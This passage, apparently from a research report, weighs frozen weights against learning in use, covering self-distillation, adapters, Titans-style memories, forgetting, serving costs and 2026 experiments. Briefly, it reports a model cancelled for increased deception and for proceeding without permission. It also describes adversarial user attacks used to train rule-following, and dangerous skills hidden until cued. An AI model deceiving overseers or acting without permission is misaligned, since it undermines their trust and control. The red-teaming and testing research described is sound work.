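- Frozen models might invent a concept that mathematicians find useful, and then use it themselves to reach results that depend on it. This would be less decisive, because it is difficult to prove that nothing like the concept was in the training data.

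### The forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects some of the evidence. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

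These results changed Patel's forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He now thinks that AI can automate AI research while remaining worse than people at most other things, and that the resulting progress will give it the abilities it lacks. He had called much the same idea implausible eleven months before, and it is close to what Kokotajlo told him in 2025.

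Patel still holds to his original complaint. Later in November, he said that models' lack of basic learning abilities made them less productive, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. Douglas's prediction for 2026 also looks wrong, at least for learning in weights, since no leading laboratory has publicly described a frontier model that updates its weights from live use.

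The late-2026 results are relevant to the argument only if the models had frozen weights. Models in products on sale almost certainly did, judging by what Anthropic and OpenAI tell customers about fixed versions. Those assurances do not cover models that the laboratories use internally, so we can be less sure about them, and a system that works on one proof for 88 hours could in principle update its weights along the way. The developers also replaced their models several times between June 2025 and November 2026, so the gains are evidence that AI can improve quickly when weights are frozen between versions, but they provide little evidence about a strict freeze.

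With that qualification, the results weaken Patel's claim that notes and contexts cannot replace learning. In software, they evidently can replace it for a day at a time, probably because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know and tests reveal many mistakes immediately. The results also weaken the idea that AI must learn like a person before it can do advanced research, though Patel no longer believes this.

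Patel's claim about local knowledge is stronger. A day-long task is too short to show whether a model would have become more useful after six months on the job, and he points out that well-scoped coding is only a small part of the economy. A controlled comparison of the same model with and without learning, over a long series of related tasks, would be a better test than either his experience with editors or the laboratories' success with code.

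Byrnes's claim is also consistent with this result, because people have already stated the Millennium Prize problems precisely. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without this ability, and that AI research may not need it either, since laboratories care more about whether a method works than about new theory. If he is right, frozen models could do much of the research that produces models able to learn on the job. A developer that still kept its weights frozen after that would give up much more than it does now.

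## How a model can learn by changing its weights in use

To learn in use, a system needs a way to turn experience into a loss, and its developer has to decide which weights the training may change. Researchers usually train the whole model on its own attempts, train a small adapter while the base model stays fixed, or build a model around a memory whose weights change as the model reads.

### Training a model on its own attempts

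Suppose a coding assistant tries the same task eight times, and its code passes the tests twice. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. Reinforcement learning then compares the attempts with one another. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use a common formula for this:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)

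The two successes score about 1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Tiwari and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 training steps on a puzzle about finding a path through a network. In live use, an assistant also usually gets only one try at each request, so its developer would have to rerun the task in a test environment or estimate the expected reward.

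Self-distillation needs no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The "student" sees only a request, such as a function to record refunds. The "teacher" sees the same request plus a good example answer, perhaps a function that stores the time in UTC. The student writes an answer, and the program compares the probabilities that the two roles give to each token:

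loss = average of log [P(answer | request) ÷ P(answer | request and example)]

The average is over answers that the student writes. The loss is zero when the model already behaves as if it had seen the example, so training moves the lesson from the context window into the weights. In practice, a mirror image of this loss worked best. The teacher's weights have to follow the student's slowly. With a frozen teacher, the student learned less, and with the student's latest weights in both roles, training became unstable.

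A model with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool for 42% of requests, and for 100% when its context included an example answer to each request. After self-distillation, it chose correctly for 70.6% of new requests without any examples. The model keeps what it learned until later training overwrites it.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from examples in context, so it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model but better on larger ones. It also takes about 2.5 times as much computation. The student sometimes copies habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The main gap for learning in use is that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on expert answers and left ordinary user conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes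 a related method that gives the teacher error messages instead of correct answers. That would suit a coding assistant, since its work produces many error messages.

### Why new learning damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different abilities share weights, and the loss for a new task does not measure performance on the old ones. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is w₁ × a + w₂ × b, where a and b are the inputs, and it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.

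The new task is to answer 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. The model first answers 1, so training raises w₁ until the answer reaches 3. Training doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the error when b is 0. The model now gets the new task right, but it answers 4 on the old one.

The model had room for both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve them both. The usual remedies help training find such a solution:

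- **Replay** mixes saved examples of the old task into the new training. Errors on the old task then count as well, which pushes w₂ down to −1.
- **Distillation from the old model** records the old model's answers and penalises the new one for departing from them. The recorded answer here is 2, so the result is the same. The penalty that protected Llama's refusals in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments works this way.
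- **Restricted updates** allow only changes that do little harm to the old task. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount keeps the old answer at 2, so training can move in that direction until it solves the new task. A cruder restriction, which simply held w₁ near its old value, would protect the old task but block the new one.

Replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, can work at a realistic scale. Hou and colleagues describe experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters were trained further on large new bodies of text. Replaying a small share of the original data kept forgetting close to negligible. A developer whose model learns from users would have to keep old examples, including some from earlier users, which may conflict with promises to delete their data.

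Training on a model's own attempts also reduces forgetting, because the answers are already fairly probable and the weights need to move less. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the benefit by teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions:

| | Chemistry questions | Average of six general benchmarks | Following instructions (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
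| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% | 66.8% |

Self-distillation taught the model more chemistry and avoided most of the damage. The model still became noticeably worse at following instructions, though this barely shows in the average. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports less forgetting from this kind of training than from imitating fixed answers.

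In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), however, a model's score on an earlier skill fell to 0% within 6 to 18 steps of training on a new one, and reinforcement learning was no safer than ordinary fine-tuning. None of the five step sizes tested produced a model that had both skills. But when the researchers added a cue that identified the old skill, the models recovered scores of between 37% and 83%. Much of the skill was still in the weights, but ordinary requests no longer brought it out. This would make repairs easier, but a test could also miss a dangerous ability that the right cue would bring back.

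Frontier models may forget less than these small ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that tasks interfere less with one another in larger models. It also notes that developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would fail if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before. But Hou and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The success of staged training seems the stronger evidence, though developers choose the data for those stages and can test the result before release.

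A model can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then tried to teach it to check facts across several documents. Its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, although the original model could learn the task. When they improved the model's written instructions alongside its weights, the instructions held part of what the model had learned, so the weights drifted up to 70% less. The model could then learn the second task almost as well as the original could. This suggests that even a developer willing to update weights should leave some lessons in text.

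### Adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The usual kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a correction to a matrix W:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but B and A together have only 131,072 entries, about 0.8% as many. However, A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16 before B expands them again, so the correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the inputs. That may be enough for the model to learn a house style but not a new profession.

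The training signal can be the same as before, such as corrected answers or rewards, but training changes only A and B. What the model learns is saved in a small file, which an operator can copy, switch off or delete. Deleting it restores the original model exactly.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it may still change the model's behaviour on old tasks. In the two-weight example, an adapter that added 2 to w₁ would make the model answer 4 on the old task while it was loaded. Training one adapter on a long series of lessons can also overwrite the earlier lessons. Separate adapters avoid this, but then something has to choose the right one for each request. An adapter is also fitted to one base model, so somebody has to train it again when the developer releases a new base model.

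### Memories that change while the model reads

Google researchers have designed models that update some of their weights during ordinary use, with no separate training run. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine a standard language-model component, which handles recent text, with a small neural network that acts as a longer-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that serve roughly as a cue and the content to recall. The memory M should return the value when it receives the key, and its loss ℓ is the squared difference between what it returns and the value. It then updates its own weights:

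S (new) = μ × S (old) − η × ∇ℓ(M old)

M (new) = (1 − α) × M (old) + S (new)

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token is surprising, meaning the memory predicted its value badly, so surprising text changes the memory most. S carries some of that surprise forward, because the sentences after a surprising statement are often worth remembering too. For each token, the model sets μ, which controls how long surprise lasts, η, which controls how large each step is, and α, which controls how much old content fades. The rest of the model's weights stay fixed. If a long document says early on that a company uses UTC, the memory may still supply that fact hundreds of pages later.

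Titans normally remembers only within one context. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up by members of the same team, says that learning typically does not carry over once the memory is cleared, and prefers the term "test time memorization". A programmer's assistant built this way would be back to using local time on Tuesday. An operator could save the memory and reload it the next day, but the model would probably need training on histories that span many days to learn what is worth keeping for that long.

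*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans from its published description because no code was available. The memory usually helped. But when the researchers froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text, accuracy barely moved over 50 passes and then slowly got worse. They suspect the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. This is weak evidence against Titans, since their models were small and recovered only about 5% of hidden words in the main language test. The largest model in the original paper had only 760 million parameters.

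*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents Hope, a later design that updates different parts of the model at different speeds. Hope replaces each of the blocks that store most of a language model's knowledge with a chain of blocks. One might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048, each adding up its gradients in between. An ordinary frozen model is the special case in which these blocks never update. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and help the fast block relearn it. Hope also adjusts its own rules for what to store and how quickly to forget.

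The researchers tested this by giving a model material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then asking it to translate them into English. A model that relied on in-context learning alone could translate either language when it studied only that one, but did far worse after studying both in sequence. With three extra levels of memory, Hope nearly matched the scores from studying one language at a time. This is promising, but learning two languages is a much smaller test than six months of work. The full version of Hope, which lacks the usual attention mechanism for looking back at earlier text, is also poor at exact recall. In one test of finding facts hidden in a 16,000-token text, it scored 14.8%, compared with 61.4% for a standard model and 60.8% for a version of Hope that kept attention.

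### What separate weights cost to serve

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Software therefore processes many users' requests together, so that the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This works only if the users share the same weights.

A model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. A rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices of a model like Llama 3 8B has about 42 million entries and occupies about 84 megabytes.

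| Arrangement | Storage for 1,000 users | Weights fetched to give 100 users one token each |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| A full copy for each user | 16,000 GB (16 TB) | 1,600 GB |
| A shared model with an adapter for each user | 16 GB + 84 GB | 16 GB + 8.4 GB |

Full copies are expensive mainly because of the data transfer and fast memory they require, since sixteen terabytes would fit on one large hard drive. As the last column shows, the chips have to fetch 100 times as much data with full copies as with a single shared model for the same work, but only about 1.5 times as much with adapters. Full copies also require enough fast memory to hold the ones in use, or the chips must keep loading them from slower storage.

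Serving adapters efficiently takes some care. An operator could add BA to W in advance, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that a single adapted model then runs as fast as the original. But doing this for every user creates full copies again. *S-LoRA* (2023) instead keeps the two parts separate:

W'x = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the input to the matrix. The software computes Wx for all users together, and then the much smaller B(Ax) for each user. *ALTO* (2026) uses the same division to train several adapters at once on one base model. AI chips handle large multiplications best, so the small calculations still add some overhead. Even so, *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that ran 25 specialised 7-billion-parameter models on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Full copies would have needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, and an A100 has at most 80.

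Models like Titans and Hope can require separate weights to be stored for each user, because each conversation changes the memory's weights differently. This is manageable if the memory is small. But the type of block that Hope updates holds about 70% of the weights in a model like Llama 3 8B, so if all of those weights differed between users, each user's copy would take up about 11 gigabytes.

A frozen model is therefore much cheaper to serve than a full set of weights for each user, but only modestly cheaper than adapters. Updating one shared model for everyone costs almost no more to serve than freezing it. Composer changes every few hours, but between changes Cursor can serve it like a frozen model. An 84-megabyte adapter might hold one laboratory's method of preparing slides, and keeping it available would cost very little.

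The larger savings from freezing are in training and testing. A developer with 1,000 adapters has to test 1,000 slightly different systems, and test each one again whenever it learns something. If one round of tests took an hour of computing, a nightly update for every user would require 1,000 hours of testing a night. Keeping each adapter file to 84 megabytes would not reduce that time.

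## How much performance freezing costs in experiments

A company that uses a frozen model does not have to start every job from scratch. It can keep notes such as the rule about UTC, or put records of earlier jobs back into the context window. An experiment that compares a model learning in its weights with a frozen model that remembers nothing therefore makes freezing look more expensive than it is. The figure that matters is the capability cost of freezing:

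capability cost = best success rate with weight updates allowed − best success rate with frozen weights

Both agents may use notes and records if they help. In experiments that allow this comparison, freezing lowers performance by anywhere from about 2 to nearly 50 percentage points. The size of the loss seems to depend mainly on what the model has to learn.

### The same tasks with and without weight updates

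The most direct comparison came in November, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The team, most of whom work at Apple, tested Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with about 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks from four environments. The model fixed issues in xarray, a Python library; handled files through simulated apps; measured temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory; and repaired faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in one environment have a lot in common, such as the layout of the code, so experience with one can help with the next.

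The model worked through each environment's tasks in five random orders. It made 16 attempts at each task, which the researchers scored before it learned from them. It then learned from those attempts, made 16 more that did not count towards the score, learned from those too and moved on to the next task. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with a new one.

Some versions of the agent learned by reinforcement learning, which changed only an adapter. Others kept their weights frozen and reread their own past attempts, with the results, in up to about 76,000 tokens of context. The software copied these records in full instead of summarising them. Of the four policies the researchers tried for choosing records, the best kept one successful attempt per task and added no more once the space ran out. The table gives average success rates with that policy:

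| Environment | No adaptation | Reinforcement learning only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps (21 tasks) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory (22 tasks) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database (44 tasks) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Records alone raised the mean by 20.6 points. Adding weight updates raised it by another 2.2, which is the performance lost by freezing in this experiment. Comparing only the first and last columns would overstate that loss as 22.8 points.

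The 2.2-point average is uncertain. The difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7 depending on task order, and it also varied by environment. Weight updates helped in all five orders in the laboratory and in four of five with the database, but in only one of five with the apps. For xarray, the frozen agent did better with a different policy for choosing records. When each agent uses its best policy there, the scores are 39.9% with weight updates and 39.4% without.

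Choosing better records could do about as much as training. The worst policy for choosing records kept both failed and successful attempts, and stopped adding records when the space was full. A frozen agent using it averaged 43.5%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 49.8%. Switching to the best policy instead raised the frozen agent's average to 49.4% without training. A developer with a poor memory system could easily think its product needs weight updates when it needs better records.

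Results also depended on the type of weight update. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried self-distillation, giving the teacher a successful attempt or the grader's comments as an example. Used alone, self-distillation averaged 27.1%, slightly worse than no adaptation. Added to records, it improved results under two of the policies and worsened them under the other two.

Some evidence suggests that the cost of freezing grows with longer work. In two larger environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding reinforcement learning to records raised success by 6.4 and 4.3 points, though the researchers tested only one task order in each. Records take up more context as they accumulate, whereas an adapter stays the same size however much it learns. Under the policies that allowed records of failed attempts, the context had room for only about three to six of the 21 earlier xarray tasks by the end. GPT-6 Astra's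 context window is about 14 times as large as the allowance in this experiment, so a leading model would also run out of room, but later.

### Why the updates helped

With the records, the agent almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, and it needed fewer steps even on tasks it completed successfully. But it also began to skip checks it still needed. It submitted more and more database repairs without running a single query first.

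Reinforcement learning brought many of the checks back, and the agent still looked things up less. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people and request payment from the three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with only records requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75, and submitted without checking again. In another, the agent with both records and reinforcement learning calculated the right amount and reread all three requests before submitting. Adding reinforcement learning raised the number of successful attempts at this task from 10 to 16 out of 16, and the share in which the agent reread the result from 6% to 44%.

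The likely explanation is that a record shows the agent a procedure that worked before, and the agent copies it even when the new task needs an extra step. Reinforcement learning rewards only success on the current task, so if attempts with a check succeed more often, training makes checking more common. Mirtaheri and colleagues regard this as consistent with their results but have not shown that the checks caused the improvement. On the electricity bill task, more than half the attempts succeeded without rereading anything, so checking cannot fully explain the improvement. Checks can also be useless. In one database task, the agent with no adaptation and the agent trained only with reinforcement learning both ran a query in every attempt, but they failed every time because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task had not specified.

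A developer could also make an agent check its work more simply than by changing its weights, either by adding a line to the instructions or by having the software reject any database repair that the agent has not run. The experiment did not test a frozen agent with either rule. If such a rule worked, it would recover some of the small amount of performance lost by freezing.

An agent might perform worse if its updates are turned off later than if it had never used them. The researchers retested one agent on the xarray tasks it had already learned from using both an adapter and records. It solved 43.8% with both, but only 23.6% with the records alone. An agent whose weights were frozen throughout averaged 29.0% as it worked through the same tasks in the same order, with records of earlier tasks but none yet of the one it was attempting. This suggests that records made by a retrained model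 may suit the original model less well, but it is a single run, and with the apps the records alone preserved most of the performance.

### Tasks where weight updates help much more

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Qwen3-8B had to obey several complicated rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B had one conversation for each of 100 scenarios, and the system saved the conversations so it could train on each one several times.

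Without adaptation, the defender kept to the rules in 27.2% of cases. Giving it examples from earlier conversations lowered this to 24.1%. Three kinds of weight update raised it to between 43.9% and 75.2%, with self-distillation doing best. The frozen model's better score, without examples, was therefore 48 percentage points below the score with self-distillation.

The model had trained on all these scenarios by the final test, so some of the gain could come from memorizing particular attacks. But on scenarios it had not yet encountered, self-distillation averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for the version with examples. That advantage is too large to dismiss, even though Fallah and colleagues built the training system they were testing and tried it on only one kind of task. They also did not test combining examples with weight updates, or other ways of writing notes.

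The two experiments may have had different results because they required different kinds of learning. An agent working on xarray benefits from knowing where things are in the code, and it can read that in a record. A defender already has the rules in front of it but gives in under pressure, and reading about how it gave in last time may not make it any firmer. Patel's saxophone student is in a similar position. This is an inference from two experiments that also differed in many other ways, but it would explain why self-distillation did so well with hostile users and so badly with apps.

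Tiwari and colleagues provide some further evidence that a model's weights can hold something that its instructions do not. After improving a model's weights and instructions together, they tested each part separately. On mathematics, success rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. On a harder version of a fact-checking test, the new weights with the old instructions scored 11.6%, the old weights with the new instructions scored 10.6%, and the new weights with the new instructions scored 21.2%.

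However, these figures do not isolate the performance lost by freezing the weights. The researchers developed the instructions alongside the changing weights, so a frozen model might have done better with instructions written for it. The starting model for mathematics was also poor at following instructions. The training used prepared sets of problems, so a developer could train on them before release and then freeze the weights.

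### Different kinds of change

A deployed model also has to cope with changes in the world. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, against four kinds of change. Two methods revised the model's instructions or notes and left its weights frozen, four changed all the weights, and two compressed context into small added or temporary weights. The two compression methods learned little that was new.

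| What changed | Frozen weights with revised instructions or notes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| The type of task: using tools, then finance, then biology | Learned finance quickly, then lost much of it during biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia over several months | Learned the most new facts, but got worse on facts that had not changed | Reinforcement learning picked up new facts with little damage, while self-distillation lost about half its score on unchanged facts |
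| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Got worse at predicting later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, while reinforcement learning got worse |
| Chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, each depending on the last | Improved at every length of chain | Improved at every length of chain |

One method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It raised performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. The weights had not changed, so the forgetting came entirely from changes to the text of the instructions.

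Harrington and colleagues conclude that methods based on instructions are not enough in most of these situations, but their design slightly favors this conclusion. Each method had to carry a single set of instructions from one task to the next, overwriting the old version each time. In practice, an operator could save the finance instructions and load them whenever a finance question arrived, which is much harder to do with a skill spread through the weights. The methods also could not look facts up, whereas a frozen model with a search tool could read the current Wikipedia article.

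Keeping separate instructions prevents forgetting but may limit learning. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about soft prompts, which are short strings of learned numbers that work like instructions. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights did better on a series of eight tasks when the researchers trained both the prompts and the weights. But prompts learned for the old weights could stop working when the weights changed, so the researchers had to adjust them each time. A developer that updates weights may therefore have to keep repairing its customers' instructions.

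The Gmail results show that both notes and weight updates can help with linked tasks. Notes raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and weight updates raised it from zero to 40.0%. These figures give little evidence about which method is better, because the model given notes had 32 billion parameters, while the one whose weights were updated had 8 billion and learned from the successful work of a stronger model.

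Other comparisons favour text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, cites a 2025 benchmark by Fan and colleagues in which external memory beat weight updates, and forgetting grew as interactions got longer. The July results are therefore better evidence that each method has weaknesses than that frozen models cannot keep up. They are also evidence against using a single figure for the performance lost by freezing, because even which type of weight update worked best varied with the situation.

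### Frontier models that keep records

Experiments on leading models show how well a frozen model can learn from experience, but not how much weight updates would add. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in June. They designed six series of tasks with hidden regularities that a model could not have learned in training. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, using as few queries as possible. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the structure of the database changes, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

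The researchers ran each system twice, with and without access to its earlier experience, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, would have a gain of 0.25, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model reached 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. GPT-5.4 reached about 20% with either its full history or Mem0, a commercial memory system, but only 7.8% with notes. More elaborate memory often cost more without improving results. A system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% and was the most expensive, at about $63 a run.

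The models tended to hold on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them, and they generalised from too few cases. On a series about studies of disease, even the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn.

Weight updates might supply some of the missing three quarters of the possible gain, but so might better notes or a model that reasons more carefully about its history. The maximum score may also be out of reach for any method. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from freezing. They tested models from early 2026, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

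A second study, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), gives a better idea of what notes can do when someone corrects the model. It used 97 customer service tasks at an imaginary bank with about 700 policy documents. The agent could search these documents, but it often missed the rule that mattered. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a short rule about what to do in that situation. It attempted every task four times, with a simulated customer who behaved a little differently each time.

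Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate over the four attempts was 0.248 without notes and 0.397 with them. The average with notes includes the first attempt, when the model had no notes about the task yet. With notes, it solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Mistral Large, a weaker model, improved from 0.064 to 0.170 with notes. When the feedback included only whether it had succeeded, not the right answer, Mistral Large reached 0.103.

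Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They ran each condition once and did not compare Spark with weight updates. The larger problem is that the model faced the same tasks again after seeing the answers. The researchers argue that it learned general rules, because it had to recognise the situation in a new conversation each time. But by the later tasks of the first round, the notes already contained lessons from many other tasks, and first-round success was still close to the level without notes. The lessons evidently helped when a problem came back but did little for new ones. This is a modest form of learning, though a useful one, since plenty of office work consists of recurring problems.

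The notes transferred well between models. Mistral Large reached 0.289 with Claude's notes, which was better than with its own, and Claude reached 0.314 with Mistral's. A company could therefore keep its notes when it replaced its model, but it would have to retrain an adapter. Comparing success rates on one fixed model doesn't show this advantage.

### What the experiments have not tested

None of the experiments that updated weights used a frontier model. Most used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, and it is hard to say whether freezing would lose more or less performance at a larger scale. Bigger models are better at using their context, which should reduce the performance lost by freezing. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation also works better on bigger models, which could increase the loss.

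The series of tasks were also short. Mirtaheri and colleagues used at most 64 tasks in one environment, and Fallah and colleagues used 100 scenarios. An assistant that handled 20 jobs each working day would complete about 2,500 in six months. Its records would outgrow the context window, and somebody would have to decide what to keep. If its weights were updated instead, small losses of earlier abilities could add up. The November comparison did not focus on whether the agent kept its general abilities, so it could have missed some of the losses caused by updating.

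Feedback was also much more reliable than in ordinary work, because a program usually graded each attempt correctly and at once. In the November experiment the agent had 32 graded attempts at every task. A real assistant usually gets one, and its user may accept a wrong answer or complain about a right one. Poor feedback would damage notes too, but someone can find and delete a bad note. On company reports, reinforcement learning got worse as it learned from a weak signal, which suggests that the experiments may overstate how well weight updates would work in ordinary use.

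Finally, these experiments hardly test the strongest arguments against frozen weights. Patel's claim is about months of practice at one job. None of the agents had nearly that much experience, and most of the tasks had a definite right answer, unlike judging whether a joke has gone on too long. Byrnes's claim is about inventing concepts and building on them over many years. No task in these studies required developing a new field of knowledge, and such a task would be hard to write because a grader has to know in advance what a correct answer looks like.

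## Periodic retraining and versioned releases

Freezing the weights between versions is a compromise between never updating them and letting the model learn in use. Experience from deployment can still change the weights, but only through a new checkpoint that the developer has tested.

Periodic retraining delays what a model can learn from use. If a programmer corrects a coding assistant's mistake about time zones on Monday and the next version comes out in two months, the correction can't affect the weights before then. Releasing more often shortens the wait, but the developer then has more versions to test and less time for each. Anthropic and OpenAI usually leave weeks or months between versions of a model, while Cursor has sometimes left only five hours.

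### Release dates in autumn 2026

新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, or one every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first three days of September, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out the same week, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

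These counts exaggerate how often any one model changes, because each company sells several:

| Model line | Earlier version | Next version | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 5, 24 July | Opus 5.5, 22 September | 60 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |
| GPT Astra | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 |
| GPT Sol | GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | 7 |
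| GPT Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | 49 |

Apart from GPT-6 Sol, which had a successor within a week, these models went seven to eleven weeks between versions.

Astra's gap would probably have been shorter if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the model after internal testers found more deception and a tendency to proceed without asking permission. The testers had a finished checkpoint to examine, and customers could keep using the old version in the meantime. OpenAI would have had no separate release to cancel if Astra had been learning continuously from live use.

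Customers also switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life in use of six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a cloud company for software developers. Most of the AI traffic Vercel handles goes to models less than two months old. An outside researcher who spends three months studying one version may therefore publish after most users have left it. But the head of one AI start-up complained to CNBC of "model fatigue", and some business customers prefer to stay on an old version.

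### Carrying notes from one version to the next

An assistant's notes can outlast the version that wrote them. Suppose the assistant keeps short notes that the software always loads, and longer documentation that it can search when necessary. When a new version comes out, the operator gives it the same files, and the new model can shorten them, correct them and delete advice it no longer needs. The assistant thus keeps what it knew about one company's habits, and the new weights improve its general ability.

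The notes have to fit in the context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the operator reserves half of it for the current task. An assistant that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill the other half in 50 days, slightly before a typical successor came out. If it wrote only 100 tokens per task and put the details in the documentation, the space would last 500 days. For most office work, storage is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty, and it is harder for a model to select the information a fresh copy of itself would need.

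Developers might be able to train this skill. One untested idea is to let a model finish a task and write notes, then give the notes to fresh copies that attempt several other tasks, some similar and some unrelated. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a small penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would discourage the model from applying a note where it doesn't belong.

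Notes transfer between models to some extent, as Tablan and colleagues found with Claude and Mistral Large. But a new version may respond differently to an old note. For example, an instruction to check every date three times might have helped a version that often made mistakes with dates, but would only slow down a more accurate successor.

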